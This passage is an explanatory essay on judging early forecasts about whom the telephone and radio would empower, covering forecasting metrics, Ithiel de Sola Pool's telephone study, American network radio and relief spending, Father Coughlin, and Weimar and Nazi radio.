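# How accurate were early forecasts about whom radio, television, cable, the web and social media would empower?

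## How an old forecast about power can be checked

When radio, television, cable television, the web and social media were new, some people expected each to give more power to listeners and voters. Others expected politicians, broadcasters, advertisers or governments to gain. Much of what they wrote survives, and all five technologies have been in wide use for well over a decade, so researchers can check who was right and whether the successful forecasters had a method that others could use.

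A forecast here means any statement, made while a technology was new, about what would follow from it, with or without a formal method. Adoption forecasts, about how many people will use a technology and by when, are fairly easy to check because companies count their subscribers. Power forecasts, about who will gain or lose influence because of the technology, are harder to check because nobody counts influence, and forecasters often left out the date or the group they expected to gain. Even when the outcome is clear, other changes in the same decades may have caused it. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who spent years studying old forecasts, wrote that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction," as quoted in American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*.

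Pool studied the telephone. It is a good case for trying out the tools because it is older than the five technologies above and its American history runs from a patent in 1876 through a long monopoly to a court-ordered break-up in 1984.

### Who can gain, and how to measure it

Four groups can gain power from a new channel. Channel owners, such as networks, cable operators and platforms, own or license the means of transmission. Speakers, such as politicians, parties, movements and advertisers, reach the public through the channel. The state can license a channel, regulate it, listen in on it or take it over. The audience listens, watches and reads, and on some channels can answer back.

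A forecast can be right about one of these groups and wrong about another. In the late nineteenth century people said that the telephone would further democracy and help grassroots organisers, according to Elon University's history of the telephone, which draws on Pool's collection. Taken as a forecast that power would spread outwards, this was reasonably accurate about callers, because subscribers could ring each other without going through an editor or a telegraph clerk. It was badly wrong about channel owners. By 1981 AT&T, the company that grew out of Alexander Graham Bell's patents, had $138 billion in assets and 1.04 million employees, more of both than any other American corporation, according to *Telephomania* (2014). The state also gained power over the network. The federal government ran the country's telephone lines from June 1918 to July 1919 and regulated AT&T as a monopoly from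 1934.

A device's effect on power depends largely on how people end up using it. Bell himself thought that broadcasting would be one of the telephone's main uses (Odlyzko, 2000, *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet*). In Budapest, a "telephone newspaper" opened in 1893 and sent news, stock prices, reports from Parliament and evening concerts by wire to subscribers, who eventually numbered more than six thousand. If this had become the telephone's main use, a handful of speakers would have addressed a large, silent audience, but callers wanted to talk to each other. Radio began as a wireless telegraph between two points and became a broadcasting medium after about two decades. Anyone who forecast either device's effect on power from its first use would have been wrong about how people would come to use it.

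Market shares give a rough measure of power concentration, at least among channel owners. Power is concentrated when a few people or organisations decide what many others can say, hear or do. To calculate the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, economists square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the squares. Four companies with 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly gives 10,000, and ten equal companies give 1,000. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. If the two smallest companies in the example merge, the index rises to 3,400, even though no customer has switched companies.

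The answer depends heavily on how the market is defined. Bell's original patents expired in 1893, and competitors quickly entered the business. *The Competitive Years*, a history of American telephony between 1894 and 1914, reports that a little over ten years later the Bell System had 1,278,000 customers and the independent companies had more than 2,000,000. Bell's share was therefore about 39%, which adds some 1,520 to the index. The independents ran 6,150 exchanges, so if most were small and separately owned, they added almost nothing. By that measure the market was fairly open. But Bell owned every long-distance line when the patents expired, so an index for long-distance calls alone would have stood at 10,000. The choice of market may also explain why Elon University says AT&T had a near monopoly by 1907, only a few years after the independents had more customers. A forecaster who promised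 competition in 1893 was right about local calls but wrong about long distance.

The index also measures only ownership. If a hundred separately owned stations all carried one network's programmes, the market would look open on the index, but it would not be open for speakers or the audience.

### Five verdicts and a score

With a group named and an outcome measured, each forecast can receive one of five verdicts.

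- **Right.** The group that the forecaster named gained or lost roughly as forecast. People said that the telephone would help doctors, police and fire crews, and so it did, though not everyone approved at first: Odlyzko mentions an Englishman who earned a reprimand for using his telephone to call the fire brigade to a neighbour's house.
- **Right direction but wrong beneficiary.** Power moved as forecast, but into other hands. A telegraph man of 1876 who expected one giant company to dominate American long-distance communication would have been right about the giant and wrong about which one. AT&T later bought Western Union, the telegraph company.
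- **Wrong.** In 1891 a Bell System technical expert declared that connecting two subscribers could "never efficiently or satisfactorily be performed by automatic apparatus" that relied on the subscriber's own intelligence. Purple Motes' *underestimating intelligence at network edges* (2010), a blog post, reprints the passage. It was a forecast about control, since it left every call in the hands of the company's operators, and subscribers went on to dial for themselves.
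- **Too vague to check.** John J. Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, looked forward to a world telephone system that would join all peoples "into one brotherhood". No date or measurement could settle that.
- **Overtaken by a policy change.** Someone who looked at AT&T's size in 1981 and forecast another generation of dominance would have had the trend right. Three years later the courts broke the company up.

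The last verdict applies only where an outside decision reversed a development that was going as forecast. Otherwise it would excuse every failed forecast. Even applying it to the AT&T case is generous to the imaginary forecaster, because the Justice Department had filed its suit in 1974 and anyone could have allowed for the chance that it would succeed.

Verdicts don't reflect how sure the forecaster was, but the Brier score does when a forecast includes a probability. It is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose three forecasters estimate the probability that a new medium will still have more than ten independent owners after ten years, and it does not. The first said 90% and scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The second said 60% and scores 0.36. The third says 50%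 to every question and always scores 0.25. If the medium had still had more than ten independent owners, the first two would have scored 0.01 and 0.16.

Over many forecasts, overconfidence worsens the score considerably. In another invented example, a forecaster says 90% ten times and is right seven times. The average score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for someone who always says 50%. Saying 70% each time would have given a better score of 0.21. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A single forecast cannot show it.

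Etheredge (1997), in *What Next?*, a lecture on Pool's legacy, recalls Pool's example of an analyst who faces three possible outcomes with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The analyst should pick the third but expect a 0.6 probability of being wrong. The Brier score, where lower is better, favours admitting this uncertainty. An analyst who says the third outcome is certain can expect a score of 0.6 on it, while one who gives it a 40% probability can expect 0.24.

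Like most old forecasts about power, the telephone forecasts quoted above give no probabilities. Treating each flat statement as a forecast of 100% would be unfair to people who wrote in the confident style of a newspaper column, so the best we can do for most of them is judge whether they came true.

### Four traps

William Orton, president of Western Union, is famous for misjudging the telephone. In late 1876 he turned down Bell's patents at $100,000, and the story goes that he asked what use the company could make of "an electrical toy". People repeat forecasts that were strikingly wrong or right and forget the rest. American Heritage mentions a book of expert blunders, *The Experts Speak*. Such a collection cannot show how often experts err, because nobody has counted the forecasts it leaves out.

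Famous lines also change as people repeat them. Many telephone histories print a scathing report in which a Western Union committee calls Bell's idea "idiotic". Elon University prints it too, but adds that some believe it apocryphal. IEEE Spectrum (1976), an engineers' magazine, introduced its own account of the refusal by saying that it "wasn't so ridiculous after all". *Bad Tech Predictions*, a list of celebrated failures, gives a short, blunt version of a remark about messenger boys by Sir William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, and dates it to 1876. In the fuller version, from 1878, Preece argued from labour costs that America had to adopt such instruments because it lacked servants, while Britain had "a superabundance of messengers, errand boys and things of that kind". He was explaining why demand would differ between the two countries at that time, which is a much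 more sensible claim than the short version suggests.

Hindsight also makes vague forecasts look exact. In 1878 the journalist Kate Field predicted that two people talking by telephone across hundreds of miles would one day "actually see each other". That sounds like a video call, but Field named no date and no group that would gain, so her prediction contains no forecast about power. A phrase can also change its meaning. Theodore Vail, AT&T's president in the years before the First World War, campaigned under the slogan "universal service", which now sounds like a promise of a telephone in every home. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the historian Milton Mueller for a narrower reading, that any telephone customer should be able to call any other. Cato has a stake in the point because it wants to abolish universal service subsidies. On that reading, though, Vail was promising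 one connected network, and the number of poor households with a telephone doesn't test that promise. A checker can guard against these mistakes by writing down the group, the date and the measurement before looking at the result.

Vail is also an example of the third trap, in which a forecast changes the policy that decides the outcome. He argued that a monopoly could run the nation's communications most efficiently. In a 1913 settlement with the government, AT&T gave up Western Union and opened its long-distance service to independent companies, and in 1934 the government accepted AT&T as a regulated monopoly. Vail ran the company that stood to own the single network and had every reason to persuade lawmakers to allow it, so its arrival is weak evidence of his foresight. Pool judged that early expectations of cheap telephone service for all had also become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A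 warning may have the opposite effect, leading a government to act and then looking false because people heeded it.

A trend that follows a technology is not proof of the technology's effect. Williams (1974), in *Television*, complained that people discuss what television has "led to" without asking whether it is reasonable to call any technology a cause. Pounds (1926), in *The Telephone Idea*, wrote of seeing millions of farm families emerge from isolation as quick communication spread. But rural mail delivery and the motor car reached the same families in the same years, so his observation cannot show which of the three was responsible. Pounds also saw "no saturation point in sight" for the telephone, yet a million fewer American farms had one in 1940 than in 1920. If the telephone had ended rural isolation, losing it should have brought the isolation back, and that would be worth checking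 before crediting the forecast. The strongest evidence comes from natural experiments, in which an accident of history or geography, such as which towns could receive a signal, determines who gets the technology.

### Pool's study of the telephone

Pool came to this work from the quantitative study of newspaper and propaganda content, which he had helped to develop as a young researcher. One early project involved hand-coding 19,553 newspaper editorials from five countries for 416 political symbols. MIT held a series of seminars for the telephone's centenary in 1976, and the resulting book, *The Social Impact of the Telephone* (1977), included an essay by Pool on what people had expected of the telephone between 1876 and the Second World War, which forecasts were good, which went astray, and why. Pool's book *Forecasting the Telephone* followed in 1983, a year before his death.

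This was the model for what scholars now call retrospective technology assessment, a study that collects old forecasts about a technology and compares them with what happened. Pool gathered 186 predictions spread over 65 years. Book and Frontani, in *Forecasting the Internet*, who built an Elon University study of the early web on the same plan, describe the procedure. They recorded who had made each prediction and which field it concerned, and then sorted it by Pool's four types:

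- **Type A:** the telephone will be used in manner x.
- **Type B:** the telephone will be used in manner x, and society will change in manner y.
- **Type C:** with wide use of the telephone, society will change in manner x.
- **Type D:** any other proposition.

Bell's idea of broadcasting over telephone wires is a Type A prediction. The expectation that people would do business by telephone, and that cities would therefore thin out, is Type B. The hope that more contact between nations would bring peace is Type C. A Type A prediction is the easiest to check, but someone has to add a further step to work out who would gain power. A Type C prediction describes a social change without a mechanism, which makes it very hard to credit or blame the telephone for the outcome. Only Type B covers both how people would use the technology and what social change would follow, so a later reader can find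 out which step was wrong.

Several of the predictions in Pool's collection concern who would gain or lose, including some about crime. Some people thought that the telephone would help the police, and others that it would help criminals. Both could be right, since both groups got the telephone, and neither prediction settles which group gained more. Pool was skeptical of the bolder claim that the telephone would defeat crime altogether. He noted that journalists and reformers had made this claim, not the people who built the telephone system or the experts in law enforcement.

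Another prediction was that the postal service would lose business to the telephone, which in the United States meant a loss for a branch of the state. Postal revenue did not fall. According to Odlyzko, the US Postal Service took in $49.6 billion in 1994 and $58.3 billion in 1997, more than a century after Bell patented the telephone. The prediction was right in the sense that the post became a much smaller business than the telephone industry, which took in $256.1 billion in 1997. But the forecast was really about how much mail would be lost to the telephone, and nobody can say how much Americans would have sent without telephones.

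Grassroots organisers were a third group of expected winners. They did gain a tool in the telephone, but so did every party machine and sales office. Elon University notes that people also expected the telephone to change marketing and politics, and that households later had to put up with telemarketers. The forecast was right that organisers would benefit, but the forecasters do not seem to have asked whether organisers would gain ground on better-funded rivals.

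Pool found that some of the forecasts "were done well and some were done badly", and that the best came from people who considered the technical and market sides together. Such forecasters would work out what the device could do and at what cost, and also who would pay for it and for what purpose. The blunders above fit this pattern quite well. The Bell expert of 1891 knew the switching equipment but misjudged the customers. Carty was precise about wireless telephony, whose range he thought only the curve of the earth would limit, but he was vague about brotherhood and did not explain how the technology would produce it.

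The evidence for Pool's finding is weaker than its fame suggests. Pool decided which forecasts had been good long after the outcome was known, when hindsight makes vague forecasts look better. Book and Frontani report that Pool found little market analysis in the predictions, so the group that combined it with technical analysis must have been small. They also report that most of the predictions discussed the economics of telephone service. Presumably many forecasters mentioned prices but few worked out an estimate of demand. According to Book and Frontani, what set the better forecasters apart remained "somewhat elusive" even to Pool.

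Another difficulty is that the people best placed to combine the two kinds of analysis worked for the telephone company. Vail, for example, left a promising career in the Post Office in 1878 to manage the young telephone business, against the advice of a superior who called the telephone "a damned old Yankee notion". Because such people could build what they foresaw, their success reflects some mixture of judgement and control, and we cannot separate the two using 186 predictions about one device.

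Forecasters with both technical knowledge and revenue data can still miss who will gain power. Odlyzko, a network researcher at AT&T Labs, argued in 2000 that advertising could never pay for the internet, since all American advertising came to $187.5 billion in 1997, well below the telephone industry's revenue. He was right that advertising would not pay for the wires, and households still pay for their connections. He allowed that advertising might support some services, but Google and Facebook used advertising money to become two of the most powerful channel owners in the world. Technical forecasts have a better record. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that about 80% of a set of 1967 forecasts on computers and communication had proved correct, against less than half in other fields. Those forecasts were about what machines would be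 able to do, and steady trends in cost and capability were already visible. Pool's telephone forecasters had no such trend to follow when predicting power.

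## Radio in the United States, 1920 to 1941

On 2 November 1920, station KDKA in Pittsburgh broadcast the results of the presidential election for eighteen hours. *Radio's Political Past* (Delli Carpini, 1993) calls this the first scheduled and advertised radio programme in America. Forecasts about radio's effect on politics soon followed, and most of those below date from 1922 to 1929. The earliest forecasters did not know who would pay for programmes, and there were no national networks until 1926.

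### What people expected

The Nation published the unsigned article *Radio as a Revolutionist* in March 1922. Herbert Hoover, who regulated radio as Secretary of Commerce, had just estimated that between 600,000 and a million Americans owned receiving sets, most of which were less than a year old. The article welcomed the chance for lonely villages to hear Broadway, but doubted that anyone could go on thinking independently once every home received nightly speeches from "the favored spokesman of those who control the 'broadcasting' stations". It allowed that these might be the fears of an older generation.

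Enthusiasts expected radio to empower the public. In May 1922 the first issue of the magazine Radio Broadcast called radio "the people's university" and said it would make government "a living thing to its citizens". A writer in the magazine also thought radio would make it easier "for the public to express itself", a forecast that listeners would answer back.

In July 1924, after radio had carried both parties' conventions for the first time, Helen Bullitt Lowry wrote in the New York Times Magazine that politics now belonged to the general public instead of the few. Sunday Magazine's *Political Revolution by Radio* reprints parts of the article. Lowry expected radio to force a remaking of "fixed political methods, bosses, and oratory", but declined to say whether the result would be better or worse. She thought only two of the nominating speeches had worked on the air, including Franklin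 Roosevelt's. Robert La Follette, the Progressive candidate for president that year, expected radio to limit the damage from misrepresentation in the newspapers.

Two years later Luther Johnson, a congressman from Texas, shared The Nation's worry about the owners. He warned the House that American politics would be "largely at the mercy" of the station operators, and that if one selfish group came to dominate broadcasting, its opponents would have no chance of competing with it for the public's attention. Nicholas Johnson, a former communications regulator, quotes a few sentences of these remarks in *Social Media Now Is Anti-Social* (2023).

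Popular Science's *7 Ways We Thought The Radio Would Transform Presidential Debates* reprints the most detailed forecast, which Earl Reeves wrote in June 1928. He predicted that radio would increase the "silent vote" by drawing in people who never went to rallies, increase the women's vote, force candidates to use facts and reasoning, and give people a wider understanding of government problems. He also expected it to bring forward campaign leaders with "radio appeal", break up party lines in some parts of the country, and make it possible for a man "to be bigger than his party".

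In 1929 the monthly magazine The Forum printed two opposing essays on radio, which the National Humanities Center's *The Radio* excerpts at length. The pulp fiction writer Jack Woodford thought radio had already declined into one more way for advertisers to pester people and would end in "blessed oblivion". James Harbord replied as president of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which made radio equipment and owned the largest network. He argued that a listener at home was free from "the contagion of the crowd", so only the logic of a speech could move him. He predicted that voters would see as well as hear the candidates by radio in 1932, and he expected international broadcasting to promote peace.

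### From open field to two companies

Public, civic and religious institutions ran most of the 400 or so stations that opened in the first years, and 70 college stations went on the air in 1922 alone. Writers in the 1990s compared this period with the early web. Many amateurs wanted to transmit as well as listen. Their signals interfered with business messages, and by March 1922 people were already calling for the federal government to regulate wavelengths.

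The weak point was the cost of programmes. People assumed that receiver sales would fund broadcasting, which worked for companies that made receivers but brought colleges no income. In August 1922 the telephone company AT&T opened station WEAF in New York on the model of a phone booth, where anyone could pay to address its listeners. The city government refused to pay to broadcast its civic messages and bought its own transmitter. Hoover found it inconceivable that the country would let radio be "drowned in advertising chatter". Then a property developer paid $50 for ten minutes on WEAF and reported $127,000 in extra sales. Stations that sold time could now hire better performers and buy stronger transmitters than stations that did not.

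Regulation widened the gap. The Radio Act of 1927 kept the channels as public property and set up a Federal Radio Commission to license their use according to the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". The commission gave commercial stations such as WEAF high-power clear channels, free of interference. College stations got low-power local frequencies, some with restricted hours. According to Delli Carpini, regulators considered commercial stations more public than college stations because, in theory, anyone with the money could buy airtime on them.

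Rorty (1932), in *Free Air*, a satirical piece for a bulletin that campaigned for educational radio, quotes the commission's own figures. In May 1927, 94 educational institutions held broadcasting licences, and by March 1931 only 49 did. They occupied 23.16 of the 440 units into which the commission divided the nation's broadcasting capacity, or about 5%. (Delli Carpini's count runs slightly lower, with 90 stations in 1927 and 46 two years later.)

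Harold Lafount, one of the commissioners, said the educators had given up their licences voluntarily, for lack of money or programmes, and that the 49 remaining educational stations used only a third of the hours assigned to them. Rorty answered that the commissioners were businessmen who put business interests first. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than either side allowed, because a station with a weak signal and bad hours will struggle to raise money and may well give up its licence "voluntarily". The unused hours do weaken the educators' case, though. Lafount also said that educational programmes had grown from almost nothing to nearly a tenth of all broadcasting time, mostly on commercial stations. If so, listeners may have lost little. The colleges lost more, since they now needed a commercial owner's permission to broadcast.

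A radio network sends one programme by wire to many stations and sells national advertisers the combined audience. RCA formed the National Broadcasting Company (NBC) in 1926 and took over AT&T's network, and the company that became the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS) followed in 1927. Brown and Reed (1942), in *Regulation of Radio Broadcasting*, explain that federal rules required each station to carry some unsponsored civic or educational programmes, and that a station could find only a limited number of such programmes and advertisers in its own town. Networks supplied both, which gave stations good reason to join.

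The contracts became stricter in stages, according to the *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941) by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had replaced the Radio Commission in 1934. Under its first contract, in September 1927, CBS bought ten hours a week outright from 16 stations at $50 an hour and barred them from joining any other network. CBS lost so much money this way that by December it had switched to options, which let it claim hours only when it needed them. By August 1929 its option covered all of a station's time.

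NBC was more relaxed at first, and in 1931 its president boasted that only the quality of its programmes held its stations together. In 1934 a third network, Mutual, started, and some NBC stations began to carry its programmes. NBC banned this in 1936. From that year both big networks also bound their stations for five years while committing themselves for only one. In 1940 Mutual, faced with a possible fourth network, put similar restrictions into its most important contracts.

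The FCC's figures for 1938 show why so few stations stayed out of the networks. The 327 network affiliates not owned by a network earned $9.7 million in total, and the 23 stations that NBC and CBS owned or operated earned nearly $5 million. The 310 independent stations together lost $149,107.

By the end of that year NBC and CBS had 267 of the country's 660 commercial stations, about 40%, in their networks. These included 50 of the 52 clear-channel stations and had over 85% of the nation's night-time transmitting power. The two companies' networks and their own stations took more than half of the industry's airtime sales, while Mutual took about 2%. Counting Mutual's affiliates, 503 of 848 stations were affiliated with a network by June 1941, according to Brown and Reed.

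Radio also shows how badly an index of ownership can understate concentration. NBC held ten station licences and CBS eight. If every other station had its own owner, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares, would be less than 20 on a count of stations, indicating almost no concentration. The index is about 3,900 when stations are grouped by network affiliation and weighted by night-time power. Stations affiliated only with NBC had 51.4% of that power, those with CBS 35.2% and those with Mutual 6.3%. Power is a crude measure of audience, and affiliates still filled some hours themselves, but the second figure is much closer to the concentration that speakers and advertisers faced.

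The networks' contracts with their affiliates limited what listeners could hear. In 1939 Mutual won the exclusive right to broadcast baseball's World Series and offered it to stations across the country, including some in the other networks. NBC and CBS reminded their affiliates that the contracts barred them from carrying it. The FCC found that thousands of potential listeners missed the games as a result. Mutual could not get a station in 45 cities of more than 50,000 people.

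In May 1941 the FCC issued eight rules against these practices. Its chairman called them a Magna Carta for stations, while the president of CBS called them a "paralyzing blow at freedom of the air". The networks sued and lost, and NBC had to sell the smaller of its two chains, which became the American Broadcasting Company (ABC).

### Listeners and relief money

Although control over the stations narrowed, some listeners gained money. Strömberg (2004), in *Radio's Impact on Public Spending*, studied a New Deal programme that distributed $3.6 billion in emergency relief between 1933 and 1935 and at its peak reached about 16% of Americans. The federal government made grants to the states, and each governor divided the money among the counties. Governors wanted votes, so their allocations show whose votes they thought worth pursuing.

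In Strömberg's model, a promise wins a vote only if the voter hears it, turns out and is undecided enough to switch. Apart from a term for how far these traits coincide in the same people, relief per head in a county is proportional to (σ × t × a × f)^α. Here σ is the share of residents who hear the promises, t is turnout, a is how much people need the money, f measures how many voters are close to undecided, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Radio should raise σ directly and t indirectly, because informed people vote more. In the early 1920s a promise of farm subsidies would have won few votes from farmers who had no daily newspaper. Ten years later a politician could make that promise on the radio and take the credit afterwards.

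The 1930 census recorded which households owned a radio. The share ranged from 0.6% to 78% across counties and averaged 26%. *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending* (Strömberg 1999), an earlier draft, uses data on about 3,000 counties and allows for unemployment, education, race and several stand-ins for income and wealth. It estimates that each extra percentage point of households with radios brought a county 0.62% more relief per head, of which 0.55 points came from voters hearing the promises and 0.07 from higher turnout. A county one standard deviation (18 percentage points) above the average in radio ownership received about 11% more relief per head, or a little over $2 on the average payment of $20.

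Radio benefited rural counties most, raising their funds by an estimated 20% compared with otherwise identical urban counties. But each governor had a limited sum to divide, so counties with many radios gained money and influence at the expense of counties with few. Counties with higher illiteracy also received less, by about 2% for each percentage point.

The draft's relief estimates do not come from a natural experiment, because people chose whether to buy a radio. Counties with many radios may have differed from others in ways that no census recorded, such as how well they lobbied the governor. Unmeasured wealth is less of a concern. Richer counties had more radios but got less relief, so any wealth that Strömberg failed to measure would make radio's effect look smaller than it was.

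### Father Coughlin

Charles Coughlin was a Catholic priest near Detroit who began with religious broadcasts and turned to politics during the Depression. CBS carried him nationally from 1930 but dropped him a year later, when he refused to tone down his attacks on bankers. He then bought time from individual stations and built his own network, which had 33 stations by 1936 and about 30 million weekly listeners. He supported Roosevelt at first but was denouncing him by 1936.

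Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, used the fact that hills weaken radio signals to estimate how Coughlin's broadcasts affected the vote. From the position and power of each transmitter, Wang calculated how strong Coughlin's signal was in each county and how strong it would have been over flat ground. Two counties with the same flat-ground signal can receive quite different actual signals because of the terrain between them and the transmitter, and that difference has nothing to do with local politics. This method is much closer to a true natural experiment than a comparison of radio ownership.

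Where the signal from stations carrying Coughlin was one standard deviation stronger, Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was a little over two percentage points lower, or about 4% of its average. Stations that did not carry Coughlin had no such effect. Wang said on the American Economic Association podcast *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021) that the result implies a persuasion rate of about 28%, which is the share of listeners not already against Roosevelt whom the broadcasts turned against him. Earlier studies estimated persuasion rates of about 11% for Fox News and between 6% and 20% for most news media.

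The persuasion rate is less certain than the effect on votes because signal strength shows only who could hear Coughlin. A Gallup figure for his regular listeners comes from a 1938 poll that asked people to recall their listening two years earlier. Even so, his influence lasted. Cities with a stronger signal were more likely to have a branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund, and this link appeared only after his broadcasts became openly antisemitic in the late 1930s.

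Coughlin lost his audience because station owners decided not to sell time for controversial subjects. The National Association of Broadcasters adopted a code to that effect in 1939, and by 1940 hardly any station would sell him airtime.

### Reeves's list, item by item

Reeves was right about the silent vote. *Radio and the Election*, a newspaper editorial from November 1928, gave radio much of the credit for that year's huge registration but admitted that its effect on the ballots would be hard to trace. Strömberg's draft later estimated the effect by following the same counties from 1920 to 1940, which rules out lasting differences between counties as an explanation. It found that about one in ten of the people who got a radio began to vote because of it. Votes cast rose from 25% to 37% of the population over those twenty years, and the draft attributes about eight of the twelve points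 to radio. That attribution is less certain, because it applies a difference between counties to the whole country.

Reeves was wrong that radio would compel facts and reasoning. He expected that a family at home, "unaffected by the ballyhoo of the mass meeting", would judge a candidate on merit. Harbord reasoned the same way a year later. Speeches did get shorter, and Republican strategists had already advised in 1924 that ten minutes was the limit and five was better. But 30 million people, also listening at home, tuned in to hear Coughlin talk about international bankers. After four years as president, Hoover thought it very hard to deal with anything on the radio "except generalities".

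Radio probably did widen public understanding of government, as predicted, but the evidence is indirect. In 1940, 52% of voters named radio as their main source of information about the campaign, against 38% for newspapers. Governors also acted as if listeners knew whom to credit for relief. But nobody tested what Americans knew about government before they had radios, so the size of the gain is unknown.

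Radio's effect on women's voting is even harder to measure. American women had won the right to vote nationwide only in 1920, and their turnout would presumably have grown even without radio as they got used to voting. Strömberg's county totals combine men and women, so they don't isolate any effect on women, and the forecast remains plausible but unproven.

Reeves correctly forecast campaign leaders with "radio appeal", but deserves little credit because such leaders already existed. Calvin Coolidge, who won in 1924, said he was lucky to have "come in with the radio" because he had a good radio voice and no gift for oratory. Both parties bought network time in 1928 and 1932.

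If the prediction about party lines referred to the coming election, it came true within five months, when Hoover carried Texas, Virginia and other states in the solidly Democratic South. Radio was probably not the reason, because Hoover's opponent, Al Smith, was a Catholic who opposed Prohibition, and both counted heavily against him there. The South returned to the Democrats in 1932.

The forecast that radio would make a man bigger than his party fits Roosevelt, who won four presidential elections and gave 28 "fireside chats" by Delli Carpini's count, or 31 by Sunday Magazine's. About 64% of the country's radios were tuned to his chat about the bank holiday. By 1940, 60% of adults had heard at least one of his broadcasts.

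How much radio contributed to this is unclear. Hoover made 95 radio addresses as president, only nine fewer than Roosevelt made in his first term. In 1932 the Republicans bought 73 hours of network time and the Democrats 52, but Hoover still lost the election, which took place during a depression. Broadcasters thought Roosevelt was a far better radio speaker, and he also had a much more appealing message.

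### The other forecasts

Harbord wrongly predicted that voters would be able to see the candidates by radio in 1932. His hope that international broadcasting would promote peace failed within the decade. As the head of RCA, he also had good reason to present radio as good for democracy. Woodford was right that advertisers would shape radio, which they were already doing, but wrong that it would fall into oblivion. By 1940, around 80% of households had a radio.

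Lowry's forecast about oratory was largely right, and he picked out Roosevelt eight years before Roosevelt became president. The forecast that the bosses would be remade is too vague to check strictly, but they clearly survived. In 1934 Tom Pendergast's machine in Kansas City helped send Harry Truman to the Senate. La Follette misjudged whom radio would help. In the 1924 campaign Republicans were on the air eight to ten times as often as his Progressives, and he accused a "radio trust" of keeping him off. The hope in Radio Broadcast that the public would find it easier to express itself was also wrong, at least on the air, where commercial stations and their sponsors took over.

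The two warnings about owners hold up better, although they were right about access to the air and wrong about elections. The Nation's writer and Congressman Johnson both saw, before the networks existed or had grown large, that control over stations could become control over what people heard. By 1938 two companies had the stations that mattered, and in 1939 the owners' association could silence Coughlin, the most popular independent speaker in the country. But owners never fully controlled politics. Conservative businesses owned a disproportionate share of the stations in the 1920s, especially the powerful ones, and Roosevelt still won. Coughlin himself had built his audience after a network dropped him.

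Congressman Johnson's warning may also have helped to prevent what it described. A year later Congress passed the Radio Act, which left private companies in charge of stations but gave a federal commission control of their licences. At first stations had to renew their licences every six months, which gave owners a reason to stay on good terms with whoever governed. In 1934 NBC and CBS gave free time to senators about 150 times, to congressmen 200 times and to governors more than 50 times. Most of the speakers supported the New Deal, and Republicans complained of manipulation. Fear of losing licences may not fully explain this, since Democrats held most of the offices and the news was mostly about their programmes. But none of the forecasters quoted above had singled out the party in power as a likely winner.

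## Radio in Germany, 1923 to 1939

The German state was involved in radio from the start. The national postal company and private investors set up nine regional broadcasting companies in 1923 and 1924, and listeners paid a fee, soon two marks a month, to receive their broadcasts. Because officials feared that party politics on the air might harm the young Weimar Republic, the state took a majority stake in the agency that produced the companies' political news, and in 1926 it banned political content altogether. No party campaigned by radio in the 1928 election, according to *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015).

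According to GI-Radar's *A Lesson From 1930s Germany*, Hans Bredow, who oversaw German radio, believed that closer state direction would keep democracy from failing. He expected state-run radio to strengthen the democrats then running the state.

### Brecht's demand and his forecast

The playwright Bertolt Brecht wrote a handful of articles, notes and speeches about radio between 1927 and 1932. The early ones are mostly mockery. Brecht had read about a radio craze in America and expected something modern, but when German stations opened, he wrote, the great triumph of technology turned out to be "a Viennese waltz and a kitchen recipe". Ströhl's *"There was nothing to say"* quotes this remark and another, in which Brecht predicted that if the bourgeoisie lasted another hundred years, it would still be drivelling about radio's possibilities.

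Brecht's fullest statement on radio is a 1932 speech, which *O rádio como aparato de comunicação* (2007) prints in full in Portuguese. He argued that nobody had asked for radio. In his view, it suddenly became possible to say everything to everyone, but there was nothing to say, so the stations copied the theatre, the opera, the lecture hall and the local newspaper. He wanted to turn radio from a means of distribution into a means of communication that would let "the listener speak as well as hear" and "organize its listeners as suppliers". The blog post *brecht suggested radio should be peer-to-peer communication* (2006) reprints the English version quoted here. Brecht proposed that ministers explain their work on the air and answer questions from the people they governed, that companies and consumers debate standards for goods, and that the public debate the price of bread.

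Most of this is a demand, which cannot turn out right or wrong. But Brecht also made factual claims, including that technical limits were not what kept listeners silent. He told his audience that if they thought his proposal utopian, they should ask themselves why.

Brecht was right that the modest version of his proposal faced no technical obstacle, since a studio needed no new equipment to put a minister and a few listeners in front of a microphone. Some private citizens already transmitted. A Nazi radio official counted 100,000 amateur and short-wave operators in Germany in 1933, compared with about 22 million listeners. The grander version, a network in which everybody could speak, was limited by the scarcity of wavelengths. Somebody would have had to decide who spoke and when, and Brecht wanted to spread that kind of power around.

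Brecht ended by calling his proposals unrealisable under the existing social order but realisable under another. The first claim held for the Weimar Republic, which lasted about six more months, but it looks weaker when applied to capitalism in general. The Federal Republic later had open-access channels and non-commercial local radio, though both stayed at the edges of broadcasting. Kawashima (2006), in *ブレヒト「ラジオ理論」の射程*, an article on the reach of Brecht's radio theory, sees a close relationship between their practice and his ideas.

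The second half is too vague to check, because Brecht, a Marxist, named no date or steps. Ströhl points out that Brecht's reasoning is circular, since better radio would help to produce a better society but only a better society could produce better radio. Brecht also did not mention in the speech that the next social order might be a Nazi one, and he fled Germany the following year.

### What the Nazis expected

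In *Propaganda and National Power* (1933), Eugen Hadamovsky, who became the Nazis' national director of programmes, wrote that "the radio itself does not determine the effect, but rather what is transmitted." He was rejecting two theories of the time. One held that radio must make people more individualistic, because each listener forms private ideas from the speaker's words. The other held that radio must make them more collective, and its supporters pointed to the spread of listeners' clubs. Hadamovsky published his views after his party had taken power, so they were as much a plan as a forecast.

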